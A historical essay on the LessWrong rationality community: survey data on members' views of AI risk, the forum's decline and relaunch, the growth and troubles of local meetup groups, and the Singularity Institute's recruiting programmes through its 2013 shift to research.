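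In *2011 Survey Results*, 231 people, or 21% of all respondents, had met other readers at a meetup. The published figure is 23.4%, presumably because it leaves out people who skipped the question. In 2012, the number was 320, or 27%. People who attend meetups may be more willing to fill in surveys, so the share among all readers was probably lower. But a survey posted on the site would also tend to miss people like one of Alexander's friends, who mostly just went to meetups and rarely looked at the site.

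Giving money was much rarer. In 2012, Alexander asked how much people had donated in a year to the Singularity Institute or the Center for Applied Rationality, a related non-profit that ran reasoning workshops. The average was $309, but at least three quarters of the 961 people who answered had given nothing. A few large donors gave most of the money.

The institute had hoped the Sequences would attract people who reasoned well, and the surveys included a small test of this. Respondents guessed a historical date and estimated the chance that their guess was close enough. In 2011 they dated Newton's *Principia* and did rather well, with an average confidence of 34% and 42% of them right. In 2012 they guessed the birth year of the statistician Thomas Bayes, and only 17% of those who were about 50% confident were right. Around 210 members with at least two years on the site and 100 karma did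 just as badly. But one question is a poor test of this skill, because a single misleading date can fool everyone at once, and the two years gave opposite results.

### How many of them worried about AI

In both survey years, only a small minority of LessWrong respondents named unfriendly AI as the most likely catastrophe, and more chose an engineered pandemic. Outsiders nevertheless often assumed that LessWrong users expected AI to kill everyone.

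| Likeliest catastrophe | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 194 (17.8%) | 272 (23.0%) |
| Unfriendly AI | 180 (16.5%) | 160 (13.5%) |
| Nuclear war | 151 (13.9%) | 155 (13.1%) |
| Environmental collapse | 145 (13.3%) | 171 (14.5%) |
| Economic or political collapse | 134 (12.3%) | 137 (11.6%) |
| Natural pandemic | 89 (8.2%) | 99 (8.4%) |
| Nanotechnology | 46 (4.2%) | 49 (4.1%) |
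| Asteroid | 46 (4.2%) | 43 (3.6%) |

The 14-vote gap between engineered pandemics and AI in 2011 could be due to chance, but the 112-vote gap in 2012 is too large for that. AI also fell behind environmental collapse in 2012.

The 2012 question was which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. One commenter pointed out that this differs from Bostrom's definition of existential risk, because humanity might recover from a disaster that killed 95% of people. The deadline probably lowered the figure for AI. Half of those who gave a date for the Singularity in 2011 put it at 2080 or later, and a quarter put it at 2150 or later, so someone could think AI was the greatest danger humanity would ever face and still answer "pandemic". Even so, five in six respondents in 2011 did not choose AI, although the site's founder hoped to recruit people to work on it.

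The people most involved with the site were more worried. In a comment on the 2011 survey results, one member measured respondents' ties to LessWrong by combining their karma, time in the community and the share of the Sequences they had read. Among 822 respondents, those with stronger ties were more likely to name unfriendly AI as the top risk, expected the Singularity sooner and thought a catastrophe before 2100 was more likely. All three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the commenter did not report how large they were.

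People who already worried about AI may have been more likely to stay on LessWrong, so a higher rate of worry among regulars would not show that the site persuaded anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000 newcomers are worried about AI and nobody ever changes their mind. If half of the worried newcomers and a sixth of the others become regulars, there will be 50 worried regulars and 150 unworried ones. A survey would then show that 25% of regulars are worried, compared with about 6% of the other newcomers.

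Telling these explanations apart would require following the same people over time. Alexander estimated that about 500 of the 2012 respondents had also taken part in 2011, but the published results do not compare their earlier and later answers.

Members with strong ties to the community were more likely to be libertarian, but almost entirely because of the longest-standing members. The commenter guessed that they had come from Overcoming Bias, a fairly libertarian blog, so this pattern looks like selection. The link between strong ties and AI remained even when the commenter measured ties only by karma and reading, leaving out time in the community. So it probably didn't arise only because the earliest members had come for AI, although people who liked the idea may still have read more.

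The results for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, fit poorly with a simple story of indoctrination. Cryonics was one of the community's favourite ideas, but members with strong ties to the community gave it a lower chance of working on average. They were also more likely to have signed up or to be considering it. Perhaps they had learned more about the difficulties but were more willing to try something unlikely to work.

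### Decline and relaunch

In 2013 Yudkowsky turned mainly to fan fiction, and Alexander started his own blog, Slate Star Codex. The EA Forum's history of the site links both changes to a decline in the number and quality of posts. By 2015, activity was a fraction of its peak. Many members had moved to other blogs, social media or local groups, and this period became known as the diaspora.

The surveys give some idea of where the audience went. In 2014, 1,503 people answered the LessWrong survey and 649 answered the one on Slate Star Codex. In 2017 the figures were about 300 and 5,500. The comparison exaggerates the change, because the number of responses depends heavily on how well the organisers advertise a survey. The largest LessWrong survey, with 3,083 responses, took place in 2016, when the forum was quiet. Its organisers had tried to reach people who had left as well as those who remained.

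A declining forum has the same kind of problem as a research field that does not exist yet. Writers want readers and readers want new posts, so each person who leaves gives the others another reason to go. Members tried some easy remedies, such as a Reddit page to collect links from the scattered blogs, but the page never attracted many people. Alexander also tried to move his blog's overflowing open threads to Reddit, without much success. People were used to going directly to his blog, and a better place for discussion elsewhere did not help them much.

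Some people thought the diaspora had been good for the community. Worley, the SL4 veteran, later argued that members had relied on Yudkowsky to lead them, and that when they no longer could, they learned to organise themselves, starting with local groups. It is hard to tell from the surviving record whether these groups drew people away from the site or gave them somewhere to go when it was already fading.

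A full-time team relaunched the forum with new software in late 2017, and the old web address switched over in March 2018. The team began by posting Yudkowsky's new book, *Inadequate Equilibria*, chapter by chapter, so readers had material from the start. It later added the Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical research. According to the EA Forum, activity recovered after the relaunch and then held steady. Earlier attempts had relied on volunteers' spare time, but the new team could keep working on the site before many writers had returned. In 2021 the team became Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that also works on other projects.

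### The forum in 2025 and 2026

Lightcone Infrastructure reported in December 2025 that LessWrong was having its busiest year yet. Almost twice as many people had visited as in 2024, and visits and page views were up by around 65%. These figures come from a fundraising appeal but are based on data from a standard web-traffic tool. Some visitors came because chatbots had recommended the site as a place to talk about AI.

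Chatbots also brought a lot of work for the moderators, whose worry in 2009 had been that members would talk too much about AI. The amount of new material submitted more than tripled, and much of it was AI-written text that broke the site's rules. Moderators now had to work out whether a person had written each post. The team built new tools that cut the time needed to process submissions by about 40%.

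The large number of submissions makes it difficult to judge the site by volume. It had 748 posts in November 2025, including 212 from Inkhaven, a programme in which 41 writers paid to spend the month at Lightcone's campus in Berkeley and publish something every day. Their posts averaged 50 karma, against about 28 for the others, and made up 11 of the month's 20 highest-scoring posts. One reader said that the front page had felt increasingly "corporate" before then, and that the Inkhaven posts covered a more interesting range of topics.

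The latest detailed survey results, published in 2025, come from 279 people who answered at the end of 2024. That is far fewer than in 2012, even though the site had much more traffic. The organiser had advertised the survey less than usual because December was busy. The respondents also seem to have been more committed, since 41% had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, compared with about a quarter in 2012. Differences between the two surveys may therefore partly reflect who answered.

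With that caution, the readership looks older and much more involved in AI. The median age was 31, and 15% worked or studied in AI, up from 3% in 2012. The median predicted date for the Singularity was 2040, compared with 2080 in the 2011 survey. Nearly a quarter considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, 29% answered "sorta", and almost half did not. The organiser himself said he skipped most of the posts about AI. About 35% had been to a meetup. The most common route to the site was still *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, nearly ten years after Yudkowsky finished it.

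Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, needed about $2 million in donations for 2026 to fund the forum and its other projects. Some of its former funders had stopped giving or cut back. Its head expected to shut the organisation down if it raised less than $1.4 million, though he promised to find a good home for the forum's archive. Lightcone's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155 raised.

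## The New York meetup and the spread of local groups

The rationality community's oldest local group is in New York, according to LessWrong's *Meetups & Local Communities*. It began on 24 April 2009, when Hanson, who was in the city for a conference on prediction markets (where people bet on future events), organised a meetup. LessWrong Wiki's *NYC meetup group* (2018) reports that about 15 people came during the night and enjoyed it so much that they wanted to meet again. One of them, Will Ryan, handed out business cards and started a mailing list. The group called itself Overcoming Bias NYC, after Hanson's blog.

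Ryan took over the group in 2010, and in March 2011 he posted a long account of it on LessWrong. He was an enthusiast who wanted people in other cities to copy him, so his account is probably more reliable about what the group did than about how well it worked.

### How the group grew

Jasen Murray organised the group for its first year. The early meetups had no fixed time or place. In August 2009 Murray promised to be at a particular spot for at least two hours, twice a month, whether or not anyone else came, so nobody else had to risk sitting there alone. Enough people liked him that several began coming every time.

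In April 2010 Murray left to run the Singularity Institute's Visiting Fellows programme, and Ryan made several changes at once. The group started meeting weekly. Members discussed specific problems instead of general theory, and they made talk of AGI and Friendly AI temporarily taboo. They also moved most meetups from a public diner to a private home, which spared them the noise and the bother of ordering food. From June, anyone could ask for a strategy session, where the others helped them plan their life. Ryan also began hugging people, and the habit spread.

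That October Ryan told everyone on the mailing list to reply or be removed from it. He wanted to find out how many members he still had and to stir up the most committed ones. The next few months were the group's liveliest. More women joined the group, which had been almost entirely male. Members set weekly goals and reported back on them, and one member, Andrew Rettek, began giving public lectures on the Sequences. Several people ended old relationships, and some of them started new ones within the group.

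Ryan wrote that members were reporting far more fun and happiness than before. The October ultimatum may explain some of this, since the people who ignored it were probably the least enthusiastic. Ryan's own experience is harder to explain that way, because he had been there since the first night and wrote that he had not previously believed life could be this much fun.

By March 2011 the group was outgrowing its usual meeting place. Ryan thought that coordination breaks down above a certain size, so he and two others set up separate weekly groups to have fewer people at each meeting. Rettek's group met at Columbia University and taught people about cognitive biases, Ryan's worked on self-improvement, and Zvi Mowshowitz's kept the old mixture of discussion and games. Members could go to any of them.

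Yudkowsky visited around this time and sent the group a letter, which he later published as *Epistle to the New York Less Wrongians* (2011). He congratulated them on connecting rationality with fun, which he had not realised was so important. He also told them that Michael Vassar, then president of the Singularity Institute, worried that they were losing track of rationality and of improving the world, and might start to wonder what rationality offered that a paleo diet did not. Yudkowsky was less worried once he had met them, but he predicted that if the group grew too large and forgot its larger purposes, the first serious setback would split it.

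He also asked them to track which of their methods worked, but there is little sign that anyone did so systematically, in New York or elsewhere. When a reader asked in 2012 whether anyone had tested whether meetups improved happiness or practical rationality, the best answer was that some of the community's surveys had included relevant questions.

### Growing through friends

The New York group grew almost entirely because members liked the company and told their friends. Ryan was clear that the growth did not come from LessWrong gaining readers, and that rationality was not the main attraction. One woman in the group said she had joined because a friend who read LessWrong invited her, and she recommended this kind of ordinary networking to groups that wanted more women.

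The taboo on AI probably made it easier to bring friends along. Ryan did not give a reason for the taboo, but it came with the shift from theory to practical problems. A guest who had never heard of LessWrong could join a conversation about changing jobs, but would need a lot of explanation to follow one about Friendly AI and might not come back. Yudkowsky's ban on discussing AI during LessWrong's first months had a similar purpose.

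The community's best-known local group therefore did very little to spread concern about AI directly while it was growing fastest. It helped indirectly, since its first organiser went to work for the Singularity Institute and people who came to socialise could hear lectures on the Sequences. It is unclear when the taboo ended, but by March 2018 the weekly topics included a theory of decision-making from MIRI and "Safely Interruptible Agents", which concerns AI systems that do not learn to resist being switched off.

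The group could grow only so far through friendships. In *New York Less Wrong*, a set of expansion plans from July 2012, McCabe wanted to grow it well beyond Dunbar's number, the roughly 150 people with whom a person can supposedly keep up stable relationships. He thought LessWrong's readership was too small for this, so the group would eventually have to recruit people who were not rationalists, and it might then lose what made it worth joining. Most of his ideas had obvious drawbacks. For example, membership fees would put off interesting newcomers, and people at joint events with other clubs tended to talk only to those they already knew.

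The group never became very large. According to the LessWrong Wiki, 7 to 15 people were coming each week in November 2017, which is no more than came on the first night. Weekly attendance understates the group's reach, though, because its annual Secular Solstice, a non-religious winter celebration, drew hundreds of people from other cities.

### Guides for other cities

Organisers elsewhere began borrowing ideas from the New York group as soon as Ryan's account appeared. Someone who had just started a group in Sydney had been searching widely for a model, and members of the Cambridge and Helsinki groups also said they would use Ryan's advice.

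Muehlhauser wanted a fuller manual. He supplied the direction and some initial research, and Kaj Sotala did almost all of the writing. The 33-page manual, *How to Run a Successful Less Wrong Meetup* (2012), drew on conversations with more than a dozen organisers. It covered finding a venue, announcing a first meetup and handling conflicts, and described nearly 20 games and exercises. In one, the calibration game, players say how confident they are in their answers to factual questions and then check how often they were right.

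Ryan had written that until the community could pay its organisers, meetups would depend on "heroes", people willing to do most of the work. Sotala kept the word but divided the work into six roles. The March 2012 draft of *How to Run a Successful Less Wrong Meetup* has a chapter on building a "team of heroes" made up of an organiser, welcomer, learning coach, content provider, visionary and networker. This was sensible, because a group with one hero is in trouble when that person moves away, but the plan needed six willing people, which many groups did not have.

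One organiser who read the draft guide warned that handing out roles too early could seem off-putting or silly, and said people should get to know each other first. Sotala added this to the guide. Another reader wanted advice on building momentum with a very small core of members. Sotala called this an excellent suggestion and asked for ideas. People proposed campus flyers, Meetup.com and bringing friends. New York's experience was not much help with this, because 15 people had come to its first meetup.

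In a later guide, *Meetup Cookbook*, maia describes six years of running groups with a spouse, first in Washington and then in San Francisco. When they took over in Washington, zero to three people came to each meetup. When they left, 7 to 10 came every week, another 20 to 30 came occasionally, and a small circle of friends met outside the meetups. San Francisco had no group when they arrived, and they built one of about the same size.

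The couple kept the work of organising to a minimum. They planned topics about six months ahead, reused the good ones, and wrote a short program that posted each announcement in four places. Most topics needed little or no preparation. In "group debugging", for instance, everyone spends three minutes silently listing problems in their life, then mentions one to three of them aloud, and people talk to whoever they think they can help. In "short talks", anyone can speak for seven minutes on anything, with three more for questions, though at most half of the talks may be about programming. The activities were mainly icebreakers, and the couple were happy for people to abandon them if a conversation was going well.

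maia found most new attendees through the LessWrong website, the opposite of what happened in New York. So growth through friends was not a general rule. It may depend on having a lively circle of friends to begin with, which maia's groups lacked at first. Getting help was slow as well. In San Francisco it took nearly four years before other people were willing to share the organising.

### How many groups there were

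In September 2011, *Weekly LW Meetups* (2011) listed 13 places with regular meetups, all in North America except London and Oxford. By early December it listed 16, with Madison, Marin, Melbourne and Ottawa added and Seattle removed.

These numbers are rough because the list's compiler relied on organisers to report changes. In another edition of *Weekly LW Meetups*, the compiler reported seeing no activity in Houston since May 2011 and asked whether a group still existed there. Yet Houston was in the title of the September 2011 edition.

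The closest modern equivalent is a pair of annual campaigns for readers of Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex. *Meetups Everywhere 2025* (Screwtape and Alexander, 2025) announced meetups in more than 180 cities, and *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026) gives the same figure. That is about eleven times the number of groups in 2011, but the counts aren't directly comparable, because the blog has a different and probably wider audience and a city can make this list with a single gathering. There is some continuity, though, since the Melbourne entry in *Meetups Everywhere 2022* (2022) came from a group that still officially called itself the LessWrong Melbourne social meetup and met once a month.

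### What eight groups achieved

In February 2018 a former Chicago organiser who posts as mingyuan published the most careful study of these groups. A year earlier, mingyuan had started a meetup, realised that it had no particular aim, and could not find anyone who had examined what meetups were for. In the study, mingyuan asked what makes a local group succeed and whether people worried about existential risk should care about meetups at all.

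To answer this, mingyuan interviewed members and organisers of eight groups around the world and collected anecdotes from dozens more. The interviewees described what their group had achieved and how their own lives would have gone without it.

The answers suggested that meetups might matter in a few ways. Meetups turned some people into active members, including friends or dates brought along by others and readers who had never taken part online. They also kept existing members interested, since people found it hard and rather sad to work on their reasoning alone. They led people to attend workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality that they would otherwise have missed, and encouraged some to move to a city with organisations working on existential risk. Some groups ran reading groups on AI alignment, but mingyuan did not know enough about them to guess their effect.

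Anecdotally, some people went to only one or two meetups, learned about the wider community, then quit their jobs and moved across the country to work for one of its organisations. Others stayed in their local group for years and had no wish to leave. If the first kind of story is common, attendance is a poor measure of how much a group does to reduce existential risk, because the members who contribute most may have attended only once or twice.

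mingyuan thought that every group needed at least one very committed organiser to last, and found that almost all the successful ones had two or more. Members of every successful long-term group often spent time together outside the meetups. Someone also had to have real authority. In Seattle different people held posts such as moderator and welcomer, while the smaller New Hampshire group had unanimously elected a dictator.

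Removing disruptive people came up in nearly every interview. Organisers hated doing it and often felt they had no right to. The only groups that reported managing it met in private homes, where the host could decide whom to invite. Even then it could be slow. In New York, members talked for several hours about one person who had been drinking and disrupting meetups for weeks. They eventually said the person could come back if sober, but the person chose not to.

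The study describes successful groups better than it explains why they succeeded. A committed organiser may well be necessary, but plenty of failed groups probably had one too, and mingyuan did not systematically compare successful groups with failed ones. People are also bad at judging how their lives would have gone without the meetups. The study did not estimate how often any of the benefits occurred, and mingyuan claimed only that meetups had "maybe marginally contributed" to lowering the risk of extinction.

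### Groups that failed

In a reply to someone who wanted to revive the Chicago group, mingyuan described how one version of it had failed. That version, which mingyuan joined in March 2015, lasted three months. The other four members then all moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to work for effective altruist organisations.

Chicago's sprawl made things worse. When the group met near the University of Chicago, few people would travel that far south, and when it moved to a library downtown, it lost nearly all of the university's students. The city also had fewer programmers than places like Seattle, where jobs at Amazon and Microsoft gave the community's typical members a reason to stay. mingyuan suggested that anyone who tried again should rotate meetings between three parts of the city, with a different host in each, and not rely on students, because they leave.

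The most common danger to a group was losing its organiser. Murray's departure from New York in 2010 did no lasting damage because Ryan was ready to take over, but many groups had no such successor. Much less is known about the people who tried a group and did not return. A New York member said that they rarely gave a reason. The member could only guess that some had moved, some had found other things to do on Tuesday evenings, and some had disliked what the group did.

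### The dispute over Berkeley

The Chicago members who left in 2015 followed many others to the Bay Area. The Singularity Institute had moved there in February 2005, according to LessWrong's *The SF Bay Area*, and GiveWell finished moving there from New York in 2013. As more organisations opened or arrived, members of other groups moved to be near them, especially to Berkeley. By 2017 organisers elsewhere were openly complaining about these departures.

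A Vancouver organiser collected their stories in *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us* (2018). In Melbourne, which had perhaps the strongest group outside the Bay Area, a whole generation of members left at about the same time. Helen Toner told the organiser she was uneasy because this might have wrecked a system that could have gone on training people for years. Seattle lost at least six members in under two years, including some organisers, and its reading group stopped meeting regularly for over a year. Both communities recovered, but the organiser had heard of others that collapsed and took years to come back, if they did at all.

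Mowshowitz, in New York, made the angriest complaint. He wrote that most of the leading rationalists who had started there were now in Berkeley, and that their departure had made the New York group "outright collapse for years". The group had just lost two more vital members and almost lost its only meeting space. He no longer wanted to put work into a local community because he did not know how to avoid losing the results to Berkeley. People also kept trying to recruit him and his wife, most recently the day before he wrote.

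The group's own history on the wiki is more cheerful. It describes the meetup in November 2017 as "still going strong", though sad to have lost two members to California. But it jumps from late 2010 to 2017, so it doesn't cover the years in which Mowshowitz saw a collapse. He also acknowledged that the collapse was partly due to MetaMed, a failed medical research company through which New York had lost several key members.

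The Vancouver organiser argued that this was bad for Berkeley too, because it was taking experienced members faster than other cities could train new ones and would run out of recruits if enough local groups collapsed. Benquo, a Berkeley member, had argued that a community should not recruit people unless it can look after them. The organiser thought that, in fairness, Berkeley owed the same care to the groups it recruited from.

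Vancouver's group kept most of its members, because Canadians have trouble getting permission to live in the United States, but it still declined. People came home from workshops in the Bay Area convinced that nothing in Vancouver could compare, and morale fell. Some put their energy into effective altruism instead. A commenter from Berkeley replied that they were confusing a workshop with ordinary life there, and that people in Berkeley had the same slump when a workshop ended. *Reflections on Berkeley REACH*, written by the founder of a community centre in the city, makes a similar point. People spoke of Berkeley as a "magical community hub", but many members there, including the founder, felt lonely, depressed or anxious.

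Another New Yorker disagreed with Mowshowitz and thought local work was worthwhile. He had also been to a workshop that spring, which made him want to improve the Tuesday meetups. Since then the group had met several new people, found a second venue in a penthouse and hosted a famous writer. He did not need people to stay for decades, because the reward was a better meetup the following week. He also noted that several of his best friends, including his wife, had moved to New York from the Bay Area.

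People who defended the concentration in Berkeley mostly accepted that it had drawbacks. Raymond Arnold, who had organised events in New York before moving, argued for it in *The Relationship Between the Village and the Mission*. A friend who had made the same move told him that New York had been like going to a rationality club once a week, whereas Berkeley was like a village of a couple of hundred people who ran into each other on the way to buy groceries. Arnold thought serious work on the world's problems depended on this closeness. In his view, the large organisations had to be near their billionaire donors, the small ones near the large ones, and anyone hoping to work for either had to be nearby too.

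Arnold also thought that Berkeley neglected its own members, because anyone competent enough to run the village soon got a job trying to save the world, leaving few people to look after it. Constantin (2017), in *The Craft is Not The Community*, had gone further, writing that Berkeley's community in practice valued "unconditional tolerance of weirdos". She was glad that such a haven existed but did not consider it a project to change the world. Arnold did not advise people to move to Berkeley just for the company, and he asked those who did move to first find someone to replace them at home.

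The pandemic scattered much of the Berkeley community in 2020, and members discussed whether to rebuild elsewhere. In *Location Discussion Takeaways* (2020), a MIRI employee argued for staying and estimated how many people a move would disrupt. There had been about 38 group houses in Berkeley and San Francisco, with perhaps five people in each, or 190 altogether. If about half of the community lived in such houses, it had around 380 members. The employee raised the estimate to 400 or more because nearly 300 people had bought tickets to a single winter event.

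The employee argued that having so many people in one place made it easy to change jobs within the community and to meet future colleagues by chance. Both the employee and Oliver Habryka, who led the relaunch of LessWrong, had worked at four of its organisations. Habryka thought it very unlikely that he would have started the relaunch if he had not known one of his collaborators socially, and he and that collaborator had both come to the Bay Area because of MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality. This is the best concrete evidence for concentrating the community in one place, because the relaunch revived a forum that people in every city used. However, it is only one case, and nobody knows what the same people would have built if they had not moved.

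Much of the dispute was about what local groups are for. Four of the five members of the 2015 Chicago group went to work for organisations in a closely related movement within three months. If the purpose is to get people working on AI risk, the group may have been a great success, but it was a disaster for anyone who wanted a community in Chicago. The MIRI employee conceded in a footnote that local groups might have been stronger without the "Berkeley brain drain". The employee still recommended staying in the Bay Area, and thought the community should do more for smaller hubs such as Prague, but had no concrete plans for doing so.

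## The Singularity Institute's recruiting programmes, 2006 to 2013

While the local groups grew mostly through friendship, the Singularity Institute was deliberately trying to build a movement with few staff. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of GiveWell, interviewed Murray and others there and published his notes. His notes list four full-time employees on salaries of about $36,000 to $80,000, plus a few people working for room, board and $1,500 a month. One broad category of the institute's work was "evangelism", which meant getting more people interested and preparing for a future Friendly AI team.

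### The Singularity Summit

The institute's biggest event was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference it founded in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The first was a free one-day event at Stanford. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the conference later had about 25 speakers over two days, on subjects including AI, robotics, brain-computer interfaces and regenerative medicine. Forbes (2009) reported that more than 800 people attended the October 2009 summit in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498. By 2011 the institute put attendance at about 1,000.

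Attending the Summit required little more than a ticket. In 2009 the speakers included an expert on ageing and the creator of a new search engine, so people could enjoy the weekend without caring much about AI risk. The Summit drew people interested in future technology, as the early mailing lists had, and MIRI later considered the lists' audience poorly suited to the work.

The institute also valued the Summit's speakers. Its 2011 plan named three who had gone on to produce important work relevant to its mission, including the philosopher David Chalmers. The plan did not explain how much the Summit had contributed to that work.

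An outsider who reviewed the institute's tax filings in 2011 expected to find that the Singularity Summit lost money, but it had made a surplus in 2010. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) argued that any donors or helpers the Summit attracted therefore came "effectively free", and that losing it would be a blow. The reviewer also hoped that press coverage would make the subject less shocking, so that experts who feared ridicule would be more willing to work on it. But the donors and helpers were free only if organising the Summit did not keep the staff from something better.

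### The Visiting Fellows

The Visiting Fellows programme required a much greater commitment, as fellows lived and worked alongside the staff for weeks or months. It followed a summer internship that began in 2008. In early 2011 the fellows were working on models of Friendliness and on what the apparent absence of aliens implies about humanity's chances of colonising the stars. Earlier fellows had written conference papers on arms control and machine ethics.

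The programme cost about $15,000 a month. The institute told Karnofsky that the programme had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations", though the notes contain no information about who donated. Donations make more sense as a measure of a recruiting programme than of a research programme.

The institute's next leader also came through the programme. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser recalled assuming he wasn't special enough to apply even as an unpaid fellow. Louie Helm, who had volunteered for the institute, called him on Skype and persuaded him to apply. Within nine months of first getting in touch, Muehlhauser had gone from intern to researcher to executive director.

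Amy Willey rose quickly at the Singularity Institute. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, she began as an intern in September 2009 and discovered in November that a contractor had embezzled money. The institute reported a loss of $118,803, nearly a fifth of its income that year. It made her chief compliance officer by the end of the year and chief operating officer in April 2010.

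Muehlhauser considered such promotions a strength, because nobody had to go through a "pay your dues" period before doing important work. They also show that the institute depended heavily on people willing to start with little or no pay. When he became director in late 2011, he said his own promotion had left the research team one member short.

### Volunteers and dinner parties

*MIRI Call for Volunteers*, posted in 2010, was aimed at students who had no money to donate and people who wanted to become fellows but could not leave work or school. Volunteers had to be able to write basic English, meet deadlines and work with little supervision. They could proofread papers, translate web pages or help at the Summit, though anyone hoping to attend free by helping was warned not to expect to see many of the talks.

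Several of the volunteer tasks were a form of recruiting. Volunteers could organise monthly dinner parties "to cultivate new supporters", host a LessWrong meetup, or remind other organisers to host one. The list also included writing for LessWrong. It is unclear how many of the dinners took place, or whether the guests knew their purpose.

One reader downvoted the call as an advertisement and complained that its opening questions were an attempt to create "fake rapport". The person who replied conceded that marketing was part of the purpose, but said the questions also showed people whether the call was meant for them.

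The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) profiled a volunteer, Ethan Dickinson, who had discovered rationality through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. After several years of growing interest, he was transcribing talks from that year's Summit. The institute hoped people would take roughly this route from fan fiction to volunteering.

### The rationality camps

In 2011 the institute turned from hosting fellows to teaching people to think and act better. It held a free week-long "minicamp" in Berkeley at the end of May, and then a ten-week Rationality Boot Camp. The announcement, *Rationality Boot Camp*, said the organisers had learned a lot from running the fellowship and wanted to try something different. Participants would practise betting at the right odds and learning from what other people know. They would also meditate and try "Rejection Therapy", making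 requests they knew people would refuse, to build social courage.

A participant started a blog about the Boot Camp in June. In *The first four days* (2011), written on a Sunday about classes from Wednesday to Friday, the blogger warned that they had probably already edited their memories into a better story. The warning is good rationality practice, but it also shows why enthusiastic participants' reports are weak evidence that such courses work.

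The institute ran two three-day minicamps and one eight-day minicamp in 2012. The advertisement, *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness*, quoted a participant from the previous summer who recommended the camp to anyone "looking for superpowers". It offered to help people apply rationality to their lives, their goals and "the making of a better world". For the 2011 minicamp, the institute had named existential risk reduction rather than a better world. The newer wording would appeal to more people, but it made the institute's reason for running the camps less clear.

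One LessWrong member thought highly of the training after seeing a friend improve from attending. The member still would not have shown *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* to an outsider, because an intensive course that charged money and promised to change people's lives could look like a Christian retreat or a multilevel marketing seminar.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) grew out of these camps. The institute announced it in spring 2012 and by summer was asking donors to help turn CFAR into a separate organisation. Supporters could already earmark gifts for it, according to *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012). CFAR ran five workshops that year, including one for entrepreneurs and one for mathematically gifted young people.

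### LessWrong "as a resource"

The institute set out how these activities fitted together in its August 2011 strategic plan. Muehlhauser had spent more than a hundred hours on the plan as an intern, working with everyone in the organisation, and the board approved it. The second of the plan's three core strategies was to "mobilize additional human capital and other resources". Under that heading, the institute planned to cultivate LessWrong and the wider rationality community "as a resource for Singularity Institute".

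The institute's recruiting plan had five parts. The institute would recruit supporters through LessWrong, use the forum to work on research problems together, and publish posts to keep it active. It would produce materials to make meetups "more fun and more productive". It would also encourage critical thinking in the wider world, because it needed more critical thinkers "for use in recruiting, project implementation, and fundraising". Sotala's later meetup guide therefore also carried out part of this plan.

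The plan called the meetups "local chapters" and named six cities with groups, plus "over 20 other locales". LessWrong's list of regular meetups the next month was about half as long, so the institute was presumably also counting groups that met occasionally. The word "chapters" suggests branches of an organisation, but people such as Ryan in New York had largely built the groups on their own.

One worry is that the institute recruited people who had come to LessWrong for other reasons. Someone might join a meetup to make better decisions or find friends, and trust the group partly because it seems to want nothing from them. If the organiser is also looking for donors and researchers, the newcomer might want to know that before deciding how much to trust the organiser's views on AI. The host of a dinner party for potential supporters has an even clearer reason to tell the guests its purpose.

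In the institute's defence, it published its aim. Yudkowsky had written in 2009 that he hoped to recruit some of LessWrong's members, and the strategic plan was available online in 2011. Members' discussion of the plan on the forum was friendly. Some asked for clearer research problems, and one donated $500 because the plan seemed a good response to earlier criticism.

Muehlhauser also saw better thinking as both part of the work on AI risk and a way to find people to do it. Like Bostrom, he thought the problem could not be solved by trial and error, so people would have to get the answer right by careful reasoning. He added that promoting rationality had brought in donations, since *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* accounted for perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the money from that summer's fundraiser.

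Publishing the plan is a good answer to the charge of deceit for people who read LessWrong closely, but a weaker one for a guest who came to a meetup with a friend and had never heard of the institute. It also does not settle whether an organisation with a cause should run a forum meant to help people think impartially about everything, including that cause. The institute had a financial interest in what members concluded about AI, and its staff wrote some of what those members read.

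Muehlhauser acknowledged that many people did not see the connection between rationality and AI, and said that a separate organisation would let them support either one without the other. The separation was fairer to donors, but it left LessWrong with the institute.

### The change of strategy in 2013

On 6 December 2012, Singularity University, a Silicon Valley organisation that taught business leaders about new technology, announced that it had bought the Summit (Singularity University, 2012). It also acquired the Singularity Institute's brand and web address, so the institute became MIRI the following month. Kurzweil had co-founded both the Summit and the university. Muehlhauser explained that the word "Singularity" had broadened in meaning since 2000, and that the money would help fund technical research.

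The institute told supporters that it had spent 12 years mainly on movement-building and it was time to say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". The community was now large enough to supply qualified researchers, if the institute could afford to hire them. Most of the proceeds from the Summit went into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team, so did not cover ordinary running costs.

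MIRI (2013) gave fuller reasons in April, after several months of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders. MIRI was not sure that more outreach would achieve much. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a new centre at Cambridge were also doing more of it, and they had a prestige that MIRI could not match. Muehlhauser had already suggested in 2011 that the institute might drop its outreach if another organisation proved much better at mobilising people.

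MIRI chose mathematics over other research partly because a mathematician can enjoy a clearly stated problem without believing that it matters to humanity's survival. MIRI could therefore skip the long explanations that had made recruiting so slow. A study of AI strategy, by contrast, depends on assumptions that many academics reject. When MIRI posted a draft result online, Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, commented within hours. However, someone who enjoys a problem for its own sake has no particular reason to keep working on the parts that matter for safety.

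The tax figures in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* show how much the organisation changed. The amounts below are in thousands of dollars.

| Year | Donations | Programme income | Asset sales | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 756 | 159 | 0 | 645 |
| 2011 | 664 | 282 | 0 | 956 |
| 2012 | 1,006 | 295 | 332 | 1,314 |
| 2013 | 1,329 | 1 | 366 | 702 |

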